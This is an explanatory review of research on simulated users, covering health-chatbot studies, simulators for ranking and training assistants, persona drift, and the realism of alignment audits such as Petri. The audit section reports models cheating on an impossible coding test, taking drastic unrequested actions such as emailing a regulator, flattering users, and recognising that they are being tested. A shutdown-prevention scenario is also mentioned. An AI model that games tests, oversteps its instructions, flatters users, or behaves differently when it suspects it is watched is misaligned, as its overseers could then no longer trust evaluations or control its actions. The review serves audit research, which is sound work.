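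Real users can be determined to get advice. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which analyses a collection of real health conversations called HealthChat-11K, notes that some users pretend to be clinicians so that the chatbot will advise them more freely. But people with real symptoms also leave things out. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a Google assistant. One version let the user guide the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user. The researchers then checked whether the assistant's five most likely diagnoses included the one that the participant reported getting from a health professional. The interviewing versions were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the user-guided one.

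This supports the view that people omit useful information even about their own illnesses, although it cannot show whether they lack knowledge or initiative. It also measures only the assistant's diagnosis, but in the Oxford study most of the loss came later, when people had to decide what to believe. Patients who gave up are also missing, since only about a third of the 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation.

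*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people gained from the conversation. Its researchers offered adults in the United States either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two assistants that led them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the structured assistants were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. But people can feel prepared and still be wrong, and participants in the Oxford study might have felt prepared too.

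### Newer models

The three models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and far better ones have replaced them. Better medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the old models already scored 94.9 per cent on their own. To do better with users, newer models would have to get more information out of them or explain suggestions more clearly. The old models had more room to improve at choosing a service. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging urgency without human users. They averaged 63.6 per cent in one format and 70.1 per cent in another, though the instructions to the models also changed between formats.

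A trial at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China comes closer to repeating the Oxford comparison with a newer model. According to the registry copy in AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, it enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Participants judged written cases using either DeepSeek or a search engine. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, another copy of the entry, lists comparisons with people's unaided first guesses, with the model alone and with doctors. Unlike SymptomAI, this design can show whether a newer model improves people's own conclusions.

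### Simulated patients who say less

When a simulated patient gives the important symptoms at the start, an assistant's failure to ask questions looks harmless. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a test with 254 synthetic cases, GPT-5 with basic instructions usually answered straight after the opening description, averaging 0.66 exchanges per case. A system designed to interview patients averaged 11.85. GPT-5 still got 86.6 per cent of the diagnoses right, against 91.3 per cent for the interviewing system, presumably because the opening description often contained enough information for a diagnosis. The difference was much larger for the list of alternative diagnoses, where GPT-5 scored 23.6 per cent and the interviewing system 46.7 per cent.

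Some developers now control what the simulated patient reveals. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adds vagueness about symptoms as a patient trait, because real patients often omit relevant details unless a doctor asks. *ELICITED* (2026) distinguishes what the assistant can see at the start, what it has to ask for, and what nobody could know until later in the visit. Both designs can show when an assistant fails to ask. To reproduce the other half of the Oxford result, a simulated patient would also have to misjudge the assistant's answers as often as people do.

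Making a simulator sound like a patient is easier. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, then built a simulator with separate settings for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. Fifteen people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones were right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. In tests of four models with five kinds of simulated patient, the patient's communication style significantly changed how urgent the models judged the case to be. An assistant tested only on articulate, cooperative patients could therefore misjudge the urgency of other patients' cases, even when the illness is the same.

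## When simulated users are used to rank and train assistants

Developers use simulated users to estimate how well an assistant will do with real people, to rank assistants, and to train them. A simulator can be good enough for one of these uses but not another. For example, a simulator that misjudges how many patients an assistant helps may still show which of two assistants helps more.

Estimating an assistant's success rate requires an accurate simulated score. Some simulators inflated GPT-5.2's success rate on τ-bench by as much as 14 points. Ranking assistants requires less accuracy, because errors common to all of them don't change their order. Suppose assistant A succeeds with 70 per cent of people and assistant B with 65 per cent. A simulator that adds 14 points to both still ranks A first. One that adds 8 points to A and 14 to B ranks B first, by 79 per cent to 78, although its errors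 are smaller on average.

Each round of training moves the assistant towards whatever raises its score with the simulated users, so their peculiarities shape what it learns. If they always state their requirements in full, for example, the assistant has no reason to learn to ask for missing ones.

### The case for ordering

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that simulated users can rank assistants. It uses 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half on maths problems and half on writing a document such as an email, a story or a blog post. Participants chose their own problem or topic, talked to the assistant for more than 20 minutes on average, and rated it from 1 to 10.

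GPT-4o then played the user with the same assistants, and another version of GPT-4o rated them on the same scale. The basic simulator knew only the task and some background. Other simulators also received a profile of the real user that GPT-4o had extracted from that person's conversation. The best profile for tutoring described how the student interacted, including message length and how often they asked for clarification. For documents, the best profile also covered writing style and preferences.

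The table shows Spearman correlations between the simulated and human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The first row uses 27 groups of conversations, three per assistant, divided by difficulty or type of document. The second row uses one average per assistant.

| | Tutoring, no profile | Tutoring, profile | Documents, no profile | Documents, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
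| 27 groups | 0.607 | 0.774 | 0.545 | 0.704 |
| Nine assistants | 0.967 | 0.883 | 0.217 | 0.367 |

Dou and colleagues treat the correlations over 27 groups as their main result, and these are high given the method. GPT-4o's ratings of the real tutoring conversations correlated with people's at 0.83, so we would not expect even a perfect simulated student to do much better with this rater. The simulated conversations also cost less than 3 per cent as much as the human ones.

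A developer choosing an assistant cares more about the second row. With nine assistants and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 120

where d is the difference between an assistant's simulated and human rank. A value of 0.967 means that Σd² is 4, so the simulator had the whole order right except for two pairs of neighbours that had swapped places. For 0.883 it is 14. With so few assistants, this is weak evidence that the profile made the ranking worse.

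The low correlations for documents are weak evidence against the simulator, because people rated most of the assistants about the same. Seven of the nine had average ratings between 8.45 and 8.82, from 51 conversations each, and a second group of people might well have ranked those seven differently. The other two averaged 7.45 and 5.92. Pearson's correlation, which takes the size of the ratings into account, was 0.931 with the profile, largely because the simulator also rated the worst assistant poorly.

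The profiles may have helped partly by carrying information about the assistant's quality into the simulated conversation. A tutoring profile records how confident and how frustrated the student seemed, and a bad tutor can make a student less confident and more frustrated. *Controllable User Simulation* gives *SimulatorArena* as an example of this problem, which labels taken from old conversations also cause. The problem could explain some of the rise from 0.607 to 0.774, but not the 0.967, which the simulator reached without a profile. Dou and colleagues later ranked 18 assistants using the same profiles for all of them. This removes the problem, but they had no human ratings for most of those assistants to check the ranking against.

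In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated models two years earlier for the PRISM collection. Each person talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary version, and one had a description of the person in its prompt. The researchers had fine-tuned the other two on the earlier ratings, one of them with an adjustment for each individual. People preferred the two fine-tuned versions to the other two, and this difference was much larger than the difference between the fine-tuned versions.

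GPT-4o then played each of the 530 participants in the same experiment and reproduced the broad order of the models, even though it was far worse at matching a person's individual choices than people were at repeating their own. The simulated users also raised different topics from people, resembled each other too closely, and were more influenced by a model's position. The matching order is good evidence that errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. But ranking four models is an easy test, since a random order would put the two fine-tuned versions on top one time in six.

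Zhou and colleagues, who ran the τ-bench study with 451 people, also consider simulators valuable for broad comparisons between models, as long as developers test any claims about real users with actual people.

### How the order can reverse

The errors no longer cancel when two assistants differ in something that matters more with real users than with simulated ones. Asking questions is a likely example, because simulated users tend to give their requirements at the start. The following table uses invented figures to compare an assistant that asks about the user's requirements before it starts with one that never asks.

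| | Asks first | Never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Success with users who volunteer everything | 86% | 90% |
| Success with other users | 80% | 40% |
| Overall, if 95% of users volunteer everything | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Overall, if 40% of users volunteer everything | 82.4% | 60.0% |

Each overall figure is a weighted average, such as 0.95 × 86 + 0.05 × 80 = 85.7. If 95 per cent of simulated users volunteer everything but only 40 per cent of real ones do, the developer will choose the assistant that never asks, although its success rate with real users is 22.4 points lower than that of the assistant that asks. The simulator's score is 27.5 points too high for the assistant that never asks, but only 3.3 points too high for the one that does.

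The two assistants draw level when the share p of users who volunteer everything satisfies

86p + 80(1 − p) = 90p + 40(1 − p)

which gives p = 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Running more simulated conversations would not help, because they would measure the wrong mix of users more precisely. Reporting the two groups separately would. The developer would notice the 40 per cent, and could recalculate the overall scores after finding out from real conversations how many users volunteer everything. This only works if the simulated users in the second group behave like their real counterparts.

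A high correlation over many assistants does not rule out such a reversal. If the simulator swaps two adjacent assistants in a ranking of nine, the correlation falls only from 1 to 0.983, even if the developer is choosing between those two.

Something similar has happened with real data. *Controllable User Simulation* compares real and simulated shoppers who talked to shoe recommenders with different styles. The simulator in the table is the standard kind, trained with labels taken from finished conversations. Its training data included neither of these two recommenders.

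| | Real shoppers | Simulated shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Words per turn with a wordy expert | 12.0 | 8.8 |
| Words per turn with a very terse assistant | 11.7 | 25.4 |
| Negative sentiment with the expert | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Negative sentiment with the terse assistant | 11.9% | 26.8% |

Real shoppers reacted similarly to the expert and terse recommenders and were, if anything, slightly less negative about the terse one. Simulated shoppers made the terse one look far worse. A simulator that updated the simulated shopper's mood after every turn and was given the recommender's instructions came much closer to real shoppers' reactions, with negative sentiment at 13.6 per cent for the expert recommender and 12.2 per cent for the terse one.

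### Training against four simulators

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues at Berkeley tested whether the choice of simulator affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, against four simulators, keeping the training method and scoring the same.

All four simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first was an ordinary prompted simulator, told to play a user who makes little effort, gives vague requests early on and sometimes makes mistakes. The second took its opening message from a real conversation and wrote the rest itself. The third also drew a persona at random for each conversation, such as an impatient user or one who makes frequent typos. The fourth also started from a real opening message, but the researchers had fine-tuned it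 on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations, much as Naous and colleagues had built UserLM-8b.

The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. The assistant held five conversations from the same starting point, each with up to five user messages. Two language models, given the user's intent, scored the assistant's helpfulness in each conversation from 0 to 10. One training run took about three days and 100,000 simulated conversations.

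Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic and answered questions about it before they started. They each wrote at least five messages. After each message, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the one they preferred, and the conversation continued from that reply. Ties count as half a win in the results.

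| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic prompted simulator, against the original assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against the original assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the basic prompted one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the prompted simulator therefore produced no detectable benefit for people, although it raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Training against the fine-tuned simulator helped moderately, with people still preferring the original assistant's reply about four times in ten. Some participants described the better assistant's writing as more personal and natural, but they tended not to choose its reply when they wanted something short.

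The people in this study compared only the two extremes. Only the fine-tuned simulator had real opening messages, so the difference between it and the basic prompted one is not purely due to how they continue a conversation. For the other two simulators, the evidence comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the next reply. Language models check each reply against a list of requirements.

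| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the original assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Prompted | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Prompted, real opening message | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Prompted, real opening message and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Giving the basic prompted simulator real openings and personas closed about half of the gap between it and the fine-tuned one. Most of that improvement came from the openings, which any developer with some real conversations can add easily. The fine-tuned simulator still outperformed the prompted one with the same openings, and the assistant trained with it won 60 per cent of comparisons against the assistant trained with the prompted one.

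The fine-tuned simulator helped more than the basic prompted one mostly in creative writing, role-play and editing, where the share of requirements met was 10 to 13 points higher. The difference was not significant in maths and programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in these subjects depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, and that talking to a better simulated user does not teach it to do so.

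### Whether a larger model helps

A larger role-playing model did not produce a significantly better assistant. When the researchers repeated the training with the persona version running on two newer models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the resulting assistants beat the original in 60.0 and 63.3 per cent of comparisons, against 61.3 per cent before. Larger fine-tuned simulators did produce better assistants. The win rate was 67.9 per cent with seven billion parameters, 68.4 with 14 billion and 75.0 with 32 billion, so nearly all of the gain came between 14 and 32 billion.

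Suh and colleagues think this is because a stronger prompted model writes more fluently but not more like a user, while a larger fine-tuned model learns users' behaviour more accurately. This fits the τ-bench results, in which newer models were not reliably better at simulating customers. However, 32 billion parameters is small compared with the leading models of 2026, and nobody in this experiment trained an assistant against one of those.

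### Testing an assistant with the simulator that trained it

The same experiment shows why a developer should not test an assistant only with the simulator used to train it. In the table, language models scored complete conversations out of 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Trained with the basic prompted simulator | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompted | 88.5 | 88.7 | 0.2 |
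| Fine-tuned | 72.9 | 82.5 | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 73.0 | 82.8 | 9.8 |

The two assistants look equally good with the prompted simulator, although people preferred the second. The last row matters most because neither assistant was trained with its simulator. The developers of that simulator had fine-tuned it on WildChat conversations with newer assistants, so the second assistant's advantage was not limited to users from one period.

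Two assistants also swapped ranks when the simulator changed. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant without a simulator, by having it write single replies to real conversations from the logs. When the prompted simulator with real openings played the user, this assistant scored 85.3 and the assistant trained with personas scored 86.3. With the simulator fine-tuned on later conversations, it led by 80.9 to 76.8. The assistant trained without a simulator also won 57.9 per cent of their comparisons on WildBench, which suggests that the prompted simulator's ranking was wrong, although WildBench favours an assistant trained on single replies.

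The assistant trained on single replies, without a simulator, did about as well on WildBench as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3 per cent of comparisons between them. A developer with enough real conversations to fine-tune a simulator could therefore use them to train the assistant directly. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did better only over whole conversations, where it scored between 0.9 and 2.2 points higher. Training on single replies does little to reward a question that becomes useful two turns later. But the whole-conversation scores all came from simulated users, and the human study did not include the assistant trained on single replies.

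### What the better simulator got right

The study does not isolate agency, because the fine-tuned simulator differed from the prompted ones in many ways. Suh and colleagues compared nine measures of how closely each simulator matched real users with the quality of the assistant trained with it. Predicting when the user would stop roughly correlated with assistant quality, as did message length and similarity of meaning, but word length and capitalisation did not.

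The evidence that learning to stop at the right time makes a simulator more useful for training is weak. The prompted simulators almost never ended a conversation and the fine-tuned ones usually did so at the right point, so any measure that separates the two types will appear to predict the assistant's quality. To find out whether stopping matters, researchers would have to train one assistant against the fine-tuned simulator and another against the same simulator without the ability to end conversations.

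As an assistant trains, its replies also become less like those in the logs, so the simulator has to respond to replies unlike any it was trained on. The researchers propose starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, which gives errors less time to build up. But these short simulations include less of what the assistant's earlier decisions lead to, so it may again fail to learn that asking a question is worthwhile.

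In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the simulated user rates each reply from 1 to 5 as part of its own assessment, and the reward comes from this rating instead of from a separate judge. Assistants trained this way were competitive with those trained using a judge, and training them took less than half the computing. They were also better than assistants trained against prompted simulators.

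Even accurate simulations of users' ratings may not train assistants well, because users can reward the wrong things. In *PRISM-X*, fine-tuning on people's ratings made the models more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People preferred these models in short conversations, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the same traits may harm users over time.

### One persona, two people

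To compare two assistants fairly, developers need to test both with the same users. They usually try to do this by giving the simulator the same persona each time, such as a 30-year-old man who wants to get fitter. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simulated person can still change depending on which assistant he talks to.

A short persona leaves most of a person's life unspecified, and the language model fills in the rest from the context, which includes what the assistant says. In one of the paper's examples, a health coach asks about exercise in technical language, and the simulator may infer that it is playing a serious athlete. If another coach talks about physical activity in general terms, the simulator may play the same persona as someone who rarely exercises. If the second simulated user is more satisfied, the second coach may be better,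 or that user may be easier to please.

In a real experiment, people's backgrounds are fixed before anyone assigns them a coach. If L is the persona, X everything it leaves out and A the assistant, then X follows the distribution P(X | L) whichever assistant they get. In the simulation it follows P(X | A, L), which can differ between assistants. The measured difference between the assistants is then

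measured difference = true effect + selection bias

and the bias can make the effect look larger, smaller or reversed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that both coaches satisfy 50 per cent of athletes and 80 per cent of other people. If 70 per cent of the technical coach's simulated users are athletes, it satisfies 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59 per cent of its users. If 20 per cent of the other coach's simulated users are athletes, it satisfies 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74 per cent. The other coach scores 15 points higher even though the two are equally good. Unlike in the earlier example, where both assistants got the same wrong mix of users, each assistant here gets a different mix, so correcting the persona's overall proportions would not be enough.

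To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something that the assistant could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship. They measure how far the answers differ between the two conditions:

D = ½ Σ |P(z | A = 1) − P(z | A = 0)|

where z is an answer. D is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Asking the simulated men in the invented example whether they are athletes would give ½ (0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5.

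The researchers ran three tests on six models as simulated users. In two, the user asked for a book or a film, and the recommender had instructions to discuss a particular title favourably or unfavourably. In the third, the user read one of two opposing statements about immigration before answering a survey question. For most models, 100 personas based on real people's age and sex went through both conditions 30 times each. In most cases, the answers about the users' backgrounds differed substantially between conditions.

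Some of the questions are less reliable than others. People may not remember whether they have heard of a film, and a statement about immigration could really change what they say about their politics. A book recommendation can't change a person's race, but for some models, questions about race and other demographic traits revealed little drift even when more specific questions revealed it. D is also slightly above zero by chance when there are few answers.

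Lin and colleagues suspect that more capable models drift more, because they are better at inferring a coherent person from the context. In the film test, the two smallest and oldest models drifted very little. But one of them, Gemma-3-4B, drifted the most in the survey, so capability does not fully explain the drift.

A simulated user can change during a conversation without drifting. A customer who drops a demand after hearing about a fee is reacting to the assistant, and a good simulation should include that. But it should not retroactively change the customer's job or habits because the assistant used a technical term. Researchers who want simulated users to change their minds therefore have to let goals and moods vary while keeping the person's past fixed.

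As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose holding more of that past constant. They ask the simulated user further questions under both conditions, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the persona for both conditions, and run the experiment again. Answers to questions related to the task, such as how many books the person reads in a year, usually reduced the drift. General facts such as region, income and education, which developers most often put in a persona, sometimes increased it. The remedy had little effect on one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the recommendation tests.

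As the personas became more detailed, the measured effect of the recommender or the statement changed at first and then settled. This suggests that drift had distorted the original comparison, but it does not show that the final figure is correct, because no real people took part in the experiment.

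## Simulated users in tests of a model's alignment

Developers also use simulated users in alignment audits, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The audits look for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user, helping with a crime or cheating on a task. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that automates such audits. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

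### How Petri works

A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. One seed in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes a user who is near the start of a manic episode and doesn't realise it. It tests whether the model will support the user's irrational plans.

A model called the auditor turns a one-paragraph seed into a whole situation. It invents the user, writes a developer's standing instructions for the model under test, and sends the user's messages. If the model under test uses a tool, such as a file search, the auditor makes up the result. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user when the facts don't support it. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists over 170 ready-made seeds and 38 scoring dimensions.

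The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach. The manic-episode seed includes an instruction to do this "liberally" whenever the target declines or gives a lukewarm response. If the target goes along with any one approach 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 per cent. An audit can therefore show that a model is capable of a behaviour without showing how often users would encounter it. Because rollbacks make results ambiguous, Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, report results separately for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over all attempts in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

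### Why an audit has to look real

An audit is informative only if the target behaves as it would with real users. A model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual, which would make it look safer than it is. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in 36.3 per cent of cases when it could reason before answering, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. A model may also suspect a test without saying so.

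A model can suspect that it is being tested because of the task itself, for example if it gives the model unusual authority or access to secrets, or because of how the auditor simulates the user and the tools. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes implausible user behaviour as a fault that developers can usually avoid, whereas many seeds only work if the task is unusual. Anthropic reduced awareness of the test in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent by revising its seeds and adding a classifier that sends unrealistic turns back for rewriting.

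### The realism win rate

Asking a model whether a single transcript comes from a test is unreliable, because models sometimes classify real conversations as tests with high confidence. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore have a judge model compare an audit with a real conversation and decide which is more realistic. They repeat this with N real conversations:

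realism win rate = 100 × (comparisons that the audit wins) / N

A judge that cannot tell the two conversations apart will give a win rate of about 50 per cent. The judge is similar to the discriminators that developers use to train simulated users, except that it sees both conversations at once.

The score depends heavily on which real conversations the judge uses for comparison. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to rank those with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. An audit about a harmful request could therefore lose most of its comparisons even if a real person had written every message.

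### Real materials in coding audits

Kissane and colleagues used five scenarios in which the user asks Sonnet 4.5 to fix a program that fails a test, and tells it not to change the test. The model can pass the test only by cheating. Normally the auditor has to invent the program, the tools and the developer's instructions. When the researchers gave the auditor real ones to copy or adapt, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent over 50 audits. The rate at which Sonnet 4.5 cheated did not change significantly.

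This is good evidence that real materials make coding audits harder to recognise, but weak evidence that recognising a test doesn't affect behaviour. The judge still identified about two thirds of the audits, and the researchers note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is being tested. The seeds may also have hidden a difference in behaviour, because they told the auditor to reword the user's request if the target asked about the impossible test instead of cheating, and to stop once it cheated. A cautious model may therefore have cheated about as often as a careless one, though after more attempts. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by excluding cases in which the user had permitted cheating or pressed for it.

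In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios with newer models. Real materials lowered cheating scores on a ten-point scale in three of four combinations of auditor and target. With the yes-or-no grading from the March study, the effect was in the same direction but was not significant. The targets may have cheated less because the audits looked more real, or because the auditors, constrained by existing code, created less tempting situations.

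The information available to the auditor can matter even more. In a separate coding scenario with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, Grok 4.5's average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read how Grok had behaved on a benchmark for cheating. Much of this increase remained when the auditor saw only a summary of the benchmark. The target model stayed the same, so the score rose because the auditor was better informed. This effect did not appear in the scenarios from the March study, at least on the ten-point scale.

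Real materials also raised the win rate only slightly when the scenario itself was suspicious. When Kissane and colleagues tested whether a model would prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. A more detailed and plausible seed raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding real materials to that seed raised it only to 19.3 per cent.

### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

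Code and tools matter less in an ordinary chat, where the auditor mostly writes the user's messages. In a companion experiment to the March study, researchers tried to improve these messages in audits for sycophancy. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, many real messages, each with a description. The auditor could then describe a message and choose from several that Llama generated to match.

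The realism win rate for the simulated user's first message rose from 23 to 47 per cent, so the message was nearly as convincing as a real one. But the win rate for whole conversations did not improve.

To find out why, the researchers analysed the reasons the judge gave when it correctly identified an audit. With the new tool, it cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7 per cent of these cases, down from 21 per cent. It still often cited the harmful scenario and the structure of the conversation, which developed too neatly. When the judge mistook a real conversation for an audit, it also often cited harmful content but rarely the structure. This suggests that the neat structure is more likely than the harmful content to be a fault of the simulation.

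The experiment shows that realistic messages were not enough. It only suggests that the scenario and structure were the remaining obstacles, because a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer. A direct test would change the structure and keep the scenario the same.

### Criticising and revising every turn

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the whole audit more realistic, one turn at a time. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next turn and a copy of the target model criticises whatever seems unrealistic. The auditor then revises the draft, and the copy picks the more realistic version. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts of each turn and revised each one twice, and the best versions then competed in a knockout. The researchers used 149 seeds.

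| Target | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, revised audits | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Criticism raised the win rate more than choosing among several drafts did. On a smaller set of seeds with Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of criticism raised it from 9 to 34 per cent, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely raised it. This suggests that the auditor's drafts tend to share the same faults.

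Copies of the target also judged the final win rate. The results therefore show that the audits became more convincing to the model under test, which is what matters for whether it recognises a test, but not that the simulated users became more like people.

The revised audits were longer and built up more gradually, with less pressure and less openly harmful intent from the user. In an ordinary audit about nutrition, the user hurled insults and repeated a dozen myths, and Sonnet 4.6 corrected every myth. In the revised version, the user objected once that something felt unfair, and Sonnet 4.6 dropped the most likely explanation and reassured them. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the ordinary audits was often a drastic step nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took fewer such steps in the revised audits, which rarely included the blunt orders and other pressures that had provoked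 them.

The auditor's behaviour affects comparisons between models. On a subset of about 50 seeds, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored similarly for concerning behaviour in ordinary audits, at 0.25 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. In revised audits, Sonnet 4.6's score rose to 0.35 while GPT-5.5's fell. A developer could therefore consider the two models about equally safe or clearly different, depending on which audits they used.

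### Initiative that serves the test

The simulated customers in τ-bench were too cooperative, but a Petri auditor can be very assertive. It raises new subjects, persists after a refusal and changes tactics. Its goal, however, comes from the researcher. A real person in a manic episode might want help spending their savings on a new business, whereas the auditor is trying to get the target to support any bad plan. If the target gives good advice, the person might take it, argue or end the conversation, but the auditor can roll the conversation back and try again. In terms of the four levels of simulated agency, the auditor makes unprompted moves and holds to a goal, but the goal is not the user's.

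The researcher's aim can change what the simulated user asks for. Souly and colleagues told their auditor to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound worrying. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's maths into one about teaching models to solve homework problems rather than give teaching advice. The target models sometimes refused to help.

More persistence can also make an audit less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor continue for up to 235 turns with rollbacks, which required about the same resources as critique refinement. The worst attempts contained more concerning behaviour than the revised audits but were much less realistic. They were also several times longer than ordinary audits, which may explain part of the difference.

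Conversely, a more realistic user may never create the situation that the researcher wants to test. Revision made the auditor follow its seed less closely, and with GPT-5.5 the score for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Realism still improved on seeds that the auditor followed about as closely as before, so the gains did not come only from abandoning the test. Anthropic found a similar problem in Petri 2.0. When it made opportunities for bad behaviour less conspicuous, some targets never noticed them.

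One solution is to start with a real person's aims. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions and had the auditor continue each one for up to three exchanges. These continuations had a win rate of 42 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the original sessions and 29 per cent for audits that the auditor built from scratch. This fits the idea that an auditor needs a real user's aims to be convincing, but the real sessions also supplied code, tool results and the user's style of writing, and the judge read the real part of each transcript along with the continuation. The result therefore doesn't show that an auditor could pursue a real person's aims through a long conversation.

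Other evidence suggests that much of the realism gap comes from the rest of the simulation rather than from the user. Meridian Labs' *Dish*, an add-on for Petri, runs the target inside the coding software that its real users have, while the same kind of auditor plays the user. In tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, this change alone raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9 to 21 per cent. They also had auditors recreate 50 real coding sessions, each cut off before the user's second message. In these recreations, neither Dish nor critique refinement on its own reached a win rate of 20 per cent with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Since the user sent only one message, based on the real one, most of the remaining gap probably came from the simulated files and tools.

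None of these studies measured an agency gap directly, because none had people play the user in the same scenarios. In a coding scenario, researchers could give one auditor the seed and another only the user's own aim, with the same software for both. They could then compare both auditors with programmers who have that aim. If the auditor with the user's aim behaved more like the programmers, the researcher's aim would account for at least part of the gap.

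## Testing assistants that act before they are asked

A proactive assistant has to work out what people want from what they are doing, but the usual simulated user does nothing the assistant can observe. A τ-bench customer who opens the chat by asking to move a flight has already named the task, so the assistant can only react. If the customer waits for the assistant to speak first, the assistant has no activity from which to guess a task. A useful test needs a simulated user who is already doing something, such as reading a wedding invitation and then opening a calendar, and who can turn down an offer of help.

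### A simulated user with a phone

In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, published in April 2026, a simulated user uses the apps on a mock phone while an assistant watches. Each app is a finite state machine, a set of screens that each have a fixed list of actions. To email a file, the user has to start a draft, set the recipient, attach the file and press send. The assistant sees each step and could do the whole job with a single command. It also sees the full text of incoming messages, while the user gets a shortened notification, as on a real phone.

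The user moves first in every turn. The assistant can then look things up in any app, and it ends its turn by either waiting or proposing a specific task. The user can accept the proposal, reject it, or ignore it and carry on. The assistant can make changes in the apps only if the user accepts.

In one of the 143 tasks, a user searching for an apartment has saved several listings when an email arrives that sets a monthly budget. The user sees a shortened notification and can open the mailbox to read the rest. The assistant reads the whole email, looks up the saved apartments and finds that several are over budget. Before changing the list, it sends the user a message that names these apartments and offers to remove them. The user approves, and the assistant removes them.

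A real person might refuse because they hope to negotiate the rent on one of the apartments. The simulated user has more freedom than a τ-bench customer because it chooses which screens to open. But its goal still comes from the developer's description of the task.

### Acceptance and interruption

GPT-5-mini played the user in the main experiment. The table shows five of the seven assistants. The last column is the proposal rate multiplied by the share of proposals that the user did not accept.

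| | Tasks completed | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Proposals not accepted, per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 12.8% | 78.2% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% | 6.3 |
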